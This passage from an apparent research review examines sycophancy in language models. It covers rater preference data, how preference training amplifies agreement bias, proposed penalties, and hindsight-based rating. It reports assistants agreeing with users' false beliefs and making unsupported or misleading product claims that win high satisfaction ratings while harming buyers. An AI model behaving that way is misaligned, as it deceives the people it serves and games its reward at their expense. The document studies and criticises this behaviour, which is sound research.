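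*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly counts politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and fitting empathy as sycophantic only when affirming the user replaces independent judgment or a needed correction. This can happen without any false statement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that praise and agreement can occur separately. An assistant can call the baker talented and still tell her that the shop will lose money, or it can accept her false figure without praising her.

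*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that also covers advice with no clear right answer. It defines an answer as socially sycophantic if it does too much to protect the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. An assistant can do this by comforting or excusing the user, hedging, suggesting only small steps or accepting a doubtful premise. In one example, a longboarder who had had several bad falls and a near miss with a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, while a human adviser called the fear a valuable friend.

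A measure that counts every agreement as a fault overstates raters' bias towards agreement. Suppose 80 of 100 users say something true and 20 say something false, and for each user a rater chooses between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. A rater who always picks the correct answer will pick the agreeing one 80 times, even with no preference for agreement. An assistant could also improve its score on this measure by contradicting users who were right.

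Sinha's *SycoBench-600* avoids this by testing both whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists wrong ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when the user states no opinion, because a model that doesn't know the answer may simply be making the same mistake as the user.

### Early evidence from human choices

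In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether crowdworkers favoured sycophantic answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

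Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

The regression does not show that workers rewarded agreement with false beliefs. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether or not the user was right. A meatless recipe for a vegetarian would score well on this feature because it meets the user's needs. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

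Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state. For each one, they compared an answer that supported the misconception with one that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the supportive answer higher 95% of the time when the correction was only a remark such as "I don't think that's right." Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the supportive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 was most inclined to treat as true, the supportive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

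Without looking anything up, five crowdworkers compared each answer that supported a misconception with a correction that included an explanation. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The setup gave the false answers an advantage, because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The experiment therefore shows that people sometimes choose a very persuasive falsehood over the truth, but it doesn't show that they favour agreement itself.

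Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. The researchers found no difference in how often the two groups accepted the user's framing or suggested only steps that would leave the situation unchanged.

Part of this pattern may arise because raters seldom saw two answers that differed in whether they accepted the user's framing. In a separate test by Cheng and colleagues, assistants accepted it in 90% of their answers. This would not explain the result for the unhelpful steps, which appeared in only 53% of answers. The comparison does not show whether the extra comfort was misplaced. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, summarising a later version of the work that covers four datasets, call the differences between preferred and rejected answers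 significant but small.

### Measuring agreement against the user's claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own study considers whether the user's claim is valid. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. An LLM judge first gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts or impossible to verify. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied fixed rules to the two labels to determine whether the answer agreed inappropriately.

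The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. A second margin counts only inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points | Margin for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
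| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The second margin is small partly because two answers seldom differed in whether they agreed inappropriately with the user. In HH-RLHF, they differed in about 15% of comparisons, and in those the crowdworkers preferred the answer that agreed inappropriately 58% of the time. Chatbot Arena visitors showed a similarly modest preference, at 55%, while the figure in Community Alignment was 50%.

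Raters also had good reason to dislike some challenges, because those answers inappropriately challenged valid claims. Preferred answers were less likely than rejected ones to do this, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment.

To check the grader, three of the paper's authors labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements and then finalised their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the answers. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority found none, so it probably overstates how common the fault is. On another 99 answers, it matched the labels agreed by five experts 92.9% of the time.

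These checks concern judgments of inappropriate agreement. The main margins depend on a harder judgment, which of two answers is more agreeable, and three different LLM graders agreed only weakly on it (Cohen's kappa between 0.29 and 0.41). All three still found a positive margin in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the margins, but an error shared by all the graders could inflate them.

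*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lean towards sycophancy by reading the internal activations of three open models. However, preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers used earlier in training.

### Where the preference appears

The overall margins conceal large differences between kinds of claim. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive figure means that people preferred the more agreeable answer:

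| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

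In HH-RLHF, raters' preference for the more agreeable answer is strongest where agreeing was right, which weakens the simple account that crowdworkers teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is more concerning because its raters' preference for agreement in the table is strongest for invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

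The smaller figures may be due to chance. The paper reports any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group of 100, half of them ties, has a margin of error of about 14 points. The +23.4 exceeds that margin, but the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero.

If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly reward answers that confirm them, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward. A model rewarded for confirming correct sums might then confirm the baker's wrong one, and even a small bias toward agreement matters if training amplifies it.

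### Who was asked, and how

A Chatbot Arena visitor who blames the other person for a quarrel may prefer the answer that takes the visitor's side. This resembles users' liking for agreeable assistants, which hired raters may not share. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the user's part, and their margin on invalid moral claims was 20 points smaller. Community Alignment's focus on differences in values may have encouraged its annotators to consider more than one side.

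The datasets also differ in content. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where claims about the user's own character are far more common. Language does not explain the difference in margins, since Community Alignment's margin was only +0.7 on its English examples alone. Nationality may matter more. Annotators in the United States tended to favour unwarranted agreement, with a margin of +10.1 on invalid factual claims.

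In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena visitors may want support most when a claim matters to them, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers may become more careful when the stakes are high, but the labels don't record anyone's reasons. Three of the paper's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result.

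### Shared beliefs and borrowed kindness

A hired rater might choose an agreeable wrong answer for two different reasons. Suppose a user writes that cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, one of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used. A rater who shares this belief and is trying to reward the truth will mark the correction down as a factual error. Another rater knows the claim is false but imagines how the user will feel, and picks the answer that sounds kinder.

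Both choices produce the same preference label, but they call for different remedies. The first rater needs better information. The second needs a clearer idea of what serves the user, and guidelines that prize supportiveness could make the problem worse. Three comparisons would help to tell them apart:

| What the rater judges | A rater who shares the belief | A rater who rewards a pleasant tone |
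|---|---|---|
| A correction and an agreement, after learning that the claim is false | Now chooses the correction | May still choose the agreement |
| A true and a false answer to a neutral question, with no belief stated | Still chooses the false answer | Has little reason to choose it |
| A warm correction and a curt agreement | Chooses the curt agreement | Chooses the warm correction |

A suitable dataset would record what each rater believed about the claim, ideally by quizzing them on another day so that the quiz did not influence the rating. It would include each request with and without the user's opinion, and both warm and curt versions of correct and incorrect answers. It would also need to link each rater's choices, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets do not reliably include rater identifiers.

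Existing results weakly support both mechanisms. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had no stake in the misconceptions and did worst on those that were easiest to believe, which is consistent with their sharing those beliefs. Cheng and colleagues found differences in tone but not in substance, which is consistent with a preference for kind wording.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also labelled users' openness to criticism, which provides a third hint. Even among valid claims, the margin was larger when the user sounded defensive or seemed to want validation than when the user invited criticism. It was 21.8 points against 13.4 in Chatbot Arena, 19.3 against 13.9 in HH-RLHF and 8.6 against 3.2 in Community Alignment. A rater's opinion of a true claim should not depend on how defensive the user sounds. In Chatbot Arena, however, the rater is usually that same user. HH-RLHF is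 better evidence that raters favour responses that are kind to someone else, but its difference is only about five points, and it comes from claims where agreeing was right.

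## How training enlarges a small rating bias

Shapira and colleagues show that training can turn raters' slight bias towards agreement into a strong bias in the policy. They also work out when this happens and when training has the opposite effect.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 62% of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that split into a reward gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. This gap is the reward tilt, the average reward of answers that agree with the belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. Suppose also that the starting policy agrees with the belief 30% of the time, that all agreeing answers share one reward, and that all correcting answers share another.

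As with the tenant's two answers, training multiplies the odds by e^(β × reward gap). Here the odds of agreement start at 0.3 / 0.7:

| Optimisation pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |

At β = 4, the policy agrees with the false belief more often than the raters preferred agreement. The 62% is made up, but it is close to the 58% for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF. With a 58% split, the policy would agree 37% of the time at β = 1 and 61% at β = 4.

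The same reasoning applies to any behaviour, such as writing long answers or using lists. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for all others. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward),

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights, e^(β × reward), than answers that don't. In the example at β = 1, agreement has a weight of 1.65 and correction a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136, and the average weight is about 1.19. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.114, which is the rise from 30% to 41%.

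When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in agreement is roughly

β × p × (1 − p) × reward tilt,

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. Only the tilt can be negative, so its sign determines whether agreement becomes more or less common.

The factor p × (1 − p) explains why a policy that already gives the same answer nearly every time changes little. The factor is 0.21 when the policy agrees 30% of the time, but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. With the same tilt of 0.5, the second policy would go from 1% to 1.6% agreement at β = 1. Strong pressure can still produce a larger change, raising agreement to about 7% at β = 4.

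At high pressure, the sign of the tilt may not determine whether agreement rises or falls, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 98% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 2%, which explain the mistake unusually well, have a reward of 3. The tilt strongly favours agreement, and at β = 1 the policy's agreement rate rises from 30% to 46%. At β = 2, however, the few excellent corrections get most of the weight, and agreement falls to 26%. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the reverse effect.

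Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but it weights each answer by how its score ranks among the starting policy's answers. In the first example, selecting the highest-scoring of four answers raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

### From raters' choices to the tilt

For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If raters make enough choices and those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the reward tilt.

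Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds in favour of agreement is negative. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat any correction 62% of the time, but the other 10% are so fawning that they win only one comparison in 200. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation pressure would make this policy agree less often.

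Real choices may not fit the formula, for instance when raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favours agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough bias produces a positive tilt even when the fit is poor. If every relevant probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the tilt is at least the average log-odds minus 0.22, so a bias of 0.5 would still produce a positive tilt. If the predictions are off by 5 points, the amount to subtract is 0.56, and a bias of 0.5 no longer guarantees a positive tilt.

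A developer cannot remove the bias by including both sides of a question in the data, because the bias is towards whatever each user believes. Raters might favour an answer that tells a user who believes in a diet that it works, and also one that tells a user who doubts the diet that it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is larger when people rate answers to their own requests, because they hold the beliefs stated in those requests. If so, that would be a reason to keep using hired raters, but the conjecture is untested.

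### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the bias, the researchers took questions with known answers from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

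The reward models scored the average correction higher than the average agreeing answer on most prompts, but they scored the agreeing answer higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

The estimate is rough. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect style. At least one prompt, which asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no misconception. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

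The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts into those with positive and negative tilt, then applied best-of-N selection to a second model, which had not written the scored answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the positive-tilt prompts and less sycophantic on the negative-tilt prompts. After PPO training, the second model was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version it started from.

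### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a way to train a policy that agrees with a false belief no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that a developer can get this policy by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief.

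To find λ, let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀. With the penalty, it multiplies them by e^(−βλ) × m₁ / m₀. Setting this factor to 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀).

If the result is negative, training already reduces agreement, and λ is 0. In the 62% example, λ is 0.5 at any pressure, and the policy still agrees 30% of the time. The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't correct existing sycophancy. It also leaves the relative probabilities of different corrections as ordinary training would set them, so the policy can still learn to write clearer ones.

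Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts.

Both versions apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. Suppose the developer instead applies the penalty of 0.5 to every prompt. On a prompt where the user is right, the starting policy agrees 70% of the time and raters prefer agreement 80% of the time. After ordinary training at β = 1, the policy would disagree with this user about 10% of the time, and the penalty would raise that to 15%.

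Training models simply to be sceptical of users could also make them reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, in which the user then tentatively suggested the right answer. A Llama 2 model prompted to reason step by step accepted 75.2% of these suggestions, but the prompting did little to reduce sycophancy. The paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, reduced sycophancy more, and the model still accepted 72.1%.

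*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often make them ignore real evidence too, even when the training also aims to keep them responsive to evidence. The two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network, which may be why they are hard to separate. Balanced data offers some protection. In the preference data described in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the user suggests the wrong answer to each question in one prompt and the right answer in another, so a model cannot do well by always disagreeing.

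The penalty also needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement. If the detector makes consistent mistakes, the model will learn to exploit them during training. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they have not trained a model with their formula.

### Sycophancy before preference training

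If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Yang and colleagues checked this in three families of open models whose developers have released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks. In the first, a model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly and the user argues for a wrong answer with invented support. The second measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on philosophy, politics or language research. The third uses Cheng and colleagues' measures of social sycophancy. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy:

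| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Supervised | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
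| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the supervised checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four were in OLMo 3. The average change across all nine was only about +0.3 points.

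The 92% figure slightly overstates how close the supervised models were to the preference-trained ones. A model that sided with users and against them equally often would score 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 went from 34.8 to 42.0 points above that baseline, so 83% of its final sycophancy by this measure was already present before preference training began.

The largest later increase was 11.7 points in OLMo 3's score on opinions. It came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, rather than answers raters approved of. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase.

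They also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. The supervised stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage, and in all three families the four datasets that scored highest on this direction were supervised. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. The direction may partly track tone or named characters, since a typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a mathematics problem about a farmer weighing his cows. The number of examples is also a poor guide to the effect of preference training, which depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones.

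### Whether the findings conflict

Shapira and colleagues' theorem predicts that preference training increases sycophancy where the tilt is positive and, under weak pressure, decreases it where the tilt is negative. An average over both kinds of prompt can hide large changes. Suppose 35% of prompts have a tilt of +0.5, the rest have a tilt of −0.5, and the starting policy agrees with the user's false belief 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 4, it would agree 76% of the time on the first group and about 5% on the second. The overall rate would still be 30%, so a benchmark that reported only this rate would show no change. Yang and colleagues did not sort their prompts by tilt, so their averages could hide such changes.

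*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a poor test of whether human raters cause sycophancy, because models largely replaced human raters in the pipelines it covers. The paper reports that for nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. A GPT judge also selected the pairs for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's preference data is a version of Tülu 3's.

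Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and had a user challenge each answer in 11 ways. The supervised checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the preference-trained checkpoint did so 32% of the time. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly at the same stage. The two studies agree on which of these models became more likely to give in, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the test.

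A preference for agreement in OLMo 3's labels does not explain the increase. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was labelled as chosen only 10.6% of the time. For true premises, the figure was 87.3%. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in when challenged. Blank and colleagues trained one model on only the pairs from these two models, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they trained with the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

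The model apparently learned the habit from small differences across thousands of ordinary answers. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs did little to reduce it. The first part of Shapira and colleagues' account can still describe what happened, since it applies to any reward, including the one implicit in DPO. The second part, which attributes the bias to judges who prefer agreement, does not fit. Human raters who never reward a false statement might still pass on sycophancy in the same way if the models that write the better answers also give in more easily.

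Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 checkpoints from five model families. An answer suggested in the prompt already influenced every pretrained model, and did so more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found this influence within the first few billion words or word fragments of OLMo-2's pretraining.

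Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected without giving a reason, while models with further training gave in more often. The tendency to give in was already present after supervised training, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2. Pretrained models gave in far more often in Yang and colleagues' study than in Yao's, but the users in Yang's study named a wrong answer and often offered invented evidence for it.

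Yao and colleagues also show why a falling score may not mean that the user has less influence. They measured how far ahead a model's own answer was before the user suggested another, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed. Later training made the lead two to twenty times as large. The models therefore changed their answers less often in response to a suggestion in the prompt, even though the suggestion moved them at least as much as before. A model that is surer of its answers will also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

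Raters may also have influenced the supervised stage indirectly. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the supervised data in these pipelines. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a dataset of human preferences on their sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than both the supervised and the preference data. This result doesn't show what the frontier models had learned from their own raters.

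Supervised data can also teach a model to agree with users, even without raters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes examples in which a user correctly finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms the answer. Every example is accurate, but models trained on them also confirm wrong answers. A developer who wants a model to check users' arithmetic would need to include examples in which the assistant corrects a mistake.

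## First impressions and later consequences

When someone rates an answer at the end of a conversation, its main consequences usually haven't happened yet. A tenant might not have heard from the landlord, or a baker might not have signed her lease. To rate how much the answer helped, the rater therefore has to predict what will happen to the person who follows it. That prediction depends partly on the answer itself, which may be the rater's main source of information. An assistant can make the prediction more favorable either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the outcome seem better than it will be.

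*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and then reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. A more convincing explanation may therefore change what users do as well as how they rate the answer.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

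*RLHS*, a 2025 paper by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, separates the forecast from the outcome mathematically. Let k be the moment when the conversation ends and N the number of later steps to consider. The user's utility is

U = sum over t from k to k + N of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does then, and r is how good that is by the user's own preferences. The number γ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

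The foresight value is the user's utility averaged over the states of the world that the user thinks possible after the conversation. The hindsight value averages the same utility using probabilities from a separate world model, which predicts what is true and what will happen. The user's beliefs affect their actions in both cases, but in the foresight value those beliefs also determine how well the actions seem to turn out.

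Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only one set in the shop might have it, with a 30% chance. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving without one is worth 0. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the buyer leaves, and the value is 0 in both foresight and hindsight. If the assistant claims that the set has 8K, the buyer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The buyer then expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 (the foresight value), but the average outcome is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 (the hindsight value). Training on the buyer's rating at the checkout would reward the unsupported claim.

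### The shopping experiment

The researchers built a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation, a buyer chose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant saw the full table of features, with some entries unspecified, while the buyer saw at most the prices. The buyer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also preferred the lowest price.

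A buyer who purchased nothing scored a utility of 0, and one whose product failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A buyer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

The assistants were two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the buyers and supplied 10,000 training comparisons of the service in two shops. When it made these comparisons right after the conversations, training raised satisfaction and lowered utility. With PPO, the Llama 2 assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the buyers must have made one. Satisfaction and utility also diverged when the assistants recommended restaurants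 or online courses.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what such training does to an assistant's claims. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that shows no regard for whether it is true. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and counted how often Llama 3 claimed that it had the feature the buyer wanted:

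| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model might have lost track of the facts, or it might have stopped reporting them. To find out, the researchers measured its belief in a statement by the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice question, then calculated

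Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 when claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model's beliefs were about as accurate as before, but its claims followed them less closely.

True but misleading statements, known as paltering, also did more damage after training. With other faults held equal, an answer containing one lowered the buyer's utility by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The paltering labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because a language model assigned them and human judges barely agreed with one another about such faults.

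The shop may also exaggerate the problem, because the buyer had no other source of information. Training there raised the rates of paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric by 27 to 58 percentage points. On a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant, the rates rose by only 8 to 10 points.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, which delays the rating until the rater has seen a plausible outcome. After the conversation, a real or simulated user decides what to do, and a world model generates the result. The rater sees this result before comparing the two conversations. In the shop example, the buyer learns whether the purchased product meets the requirement. The developer can use the resulting preference labels in PPO or DPO as usual.

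The method works only if the world model doesn't take its facts from the assistant. If the world model used the false claim about the television, it would simulate a satisfied owner, and the claim would earn a high rating. If it relies on the product table instead, it will simulate a disappointed owner. Persuading the buyer that the television has 8K resolution doesn't change the resolution in the simulation, so the assistant has no incentive to create false hopes about the purchase.

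This independence offers some protection even when the world model makes mistakes. With hindsight from the 70B model, the Llama 2 assistant reached a utility of 0.18 instead of −0.71. When the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12.

Independent errors can still do harm. Suppose the world model wrongly gives the television an 80% chance of having 8K. Buying it then appears to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than leaving the shop is worth. The assistant can't make this error worse, but training would reward it for whatever persuades the buyer to purchase the television, including a false claim.

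To test the trained assistants, the researchers recruited 200 participants and gave each a shopping scenario with a requirement. Half used a Llama 3 assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received replies the assistant had written in advance. They chose whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

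| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings correlated with utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant. First impressions can therefore be informative when the assistant is truthful. However, the immediate ratings were almost the same for both assistants, so a developer who looked only at those ratings couldn't have told which assistant was truthful and might have released the worse one.

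The study is strong evidence that users can be satisfied despite a bad outcome, but it covers only ten scenarios and no one made a real purchase. Participants also gave the hindsight rating just after a message about the requirement, which is most of what the utility rule measures, so some agreement between the rating and the utility score was to be expected.

### Limits of simulated hindsight

In the training experiments, a language model supplied all the ratings, including the immediate ones. The fall in utility therefore shows what an assistant can learn from a model's first impressions, and human raters might be more suspicious. To check whether the model could stand in for people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for shopping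 scenarios with one clear requirement, but majority choices hide differences between people.

A rater who sees only the outcome of a choice may not notice that the user missed a better option. *RLHS* describes a buyer who wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Products A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only A was suitable, so the buyer chose A. The utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but the buyer would learn only that A had the right racks and would have no reason to complain. The researchers also trained some assistants with full information about every product, which would reveal that B was suitable too, but people outside a simulation rarely learn so much about the options they rejected.

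The shop also involves a single decision, so the user's behaviour is fairly easy to simulate. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the customer's actual message.

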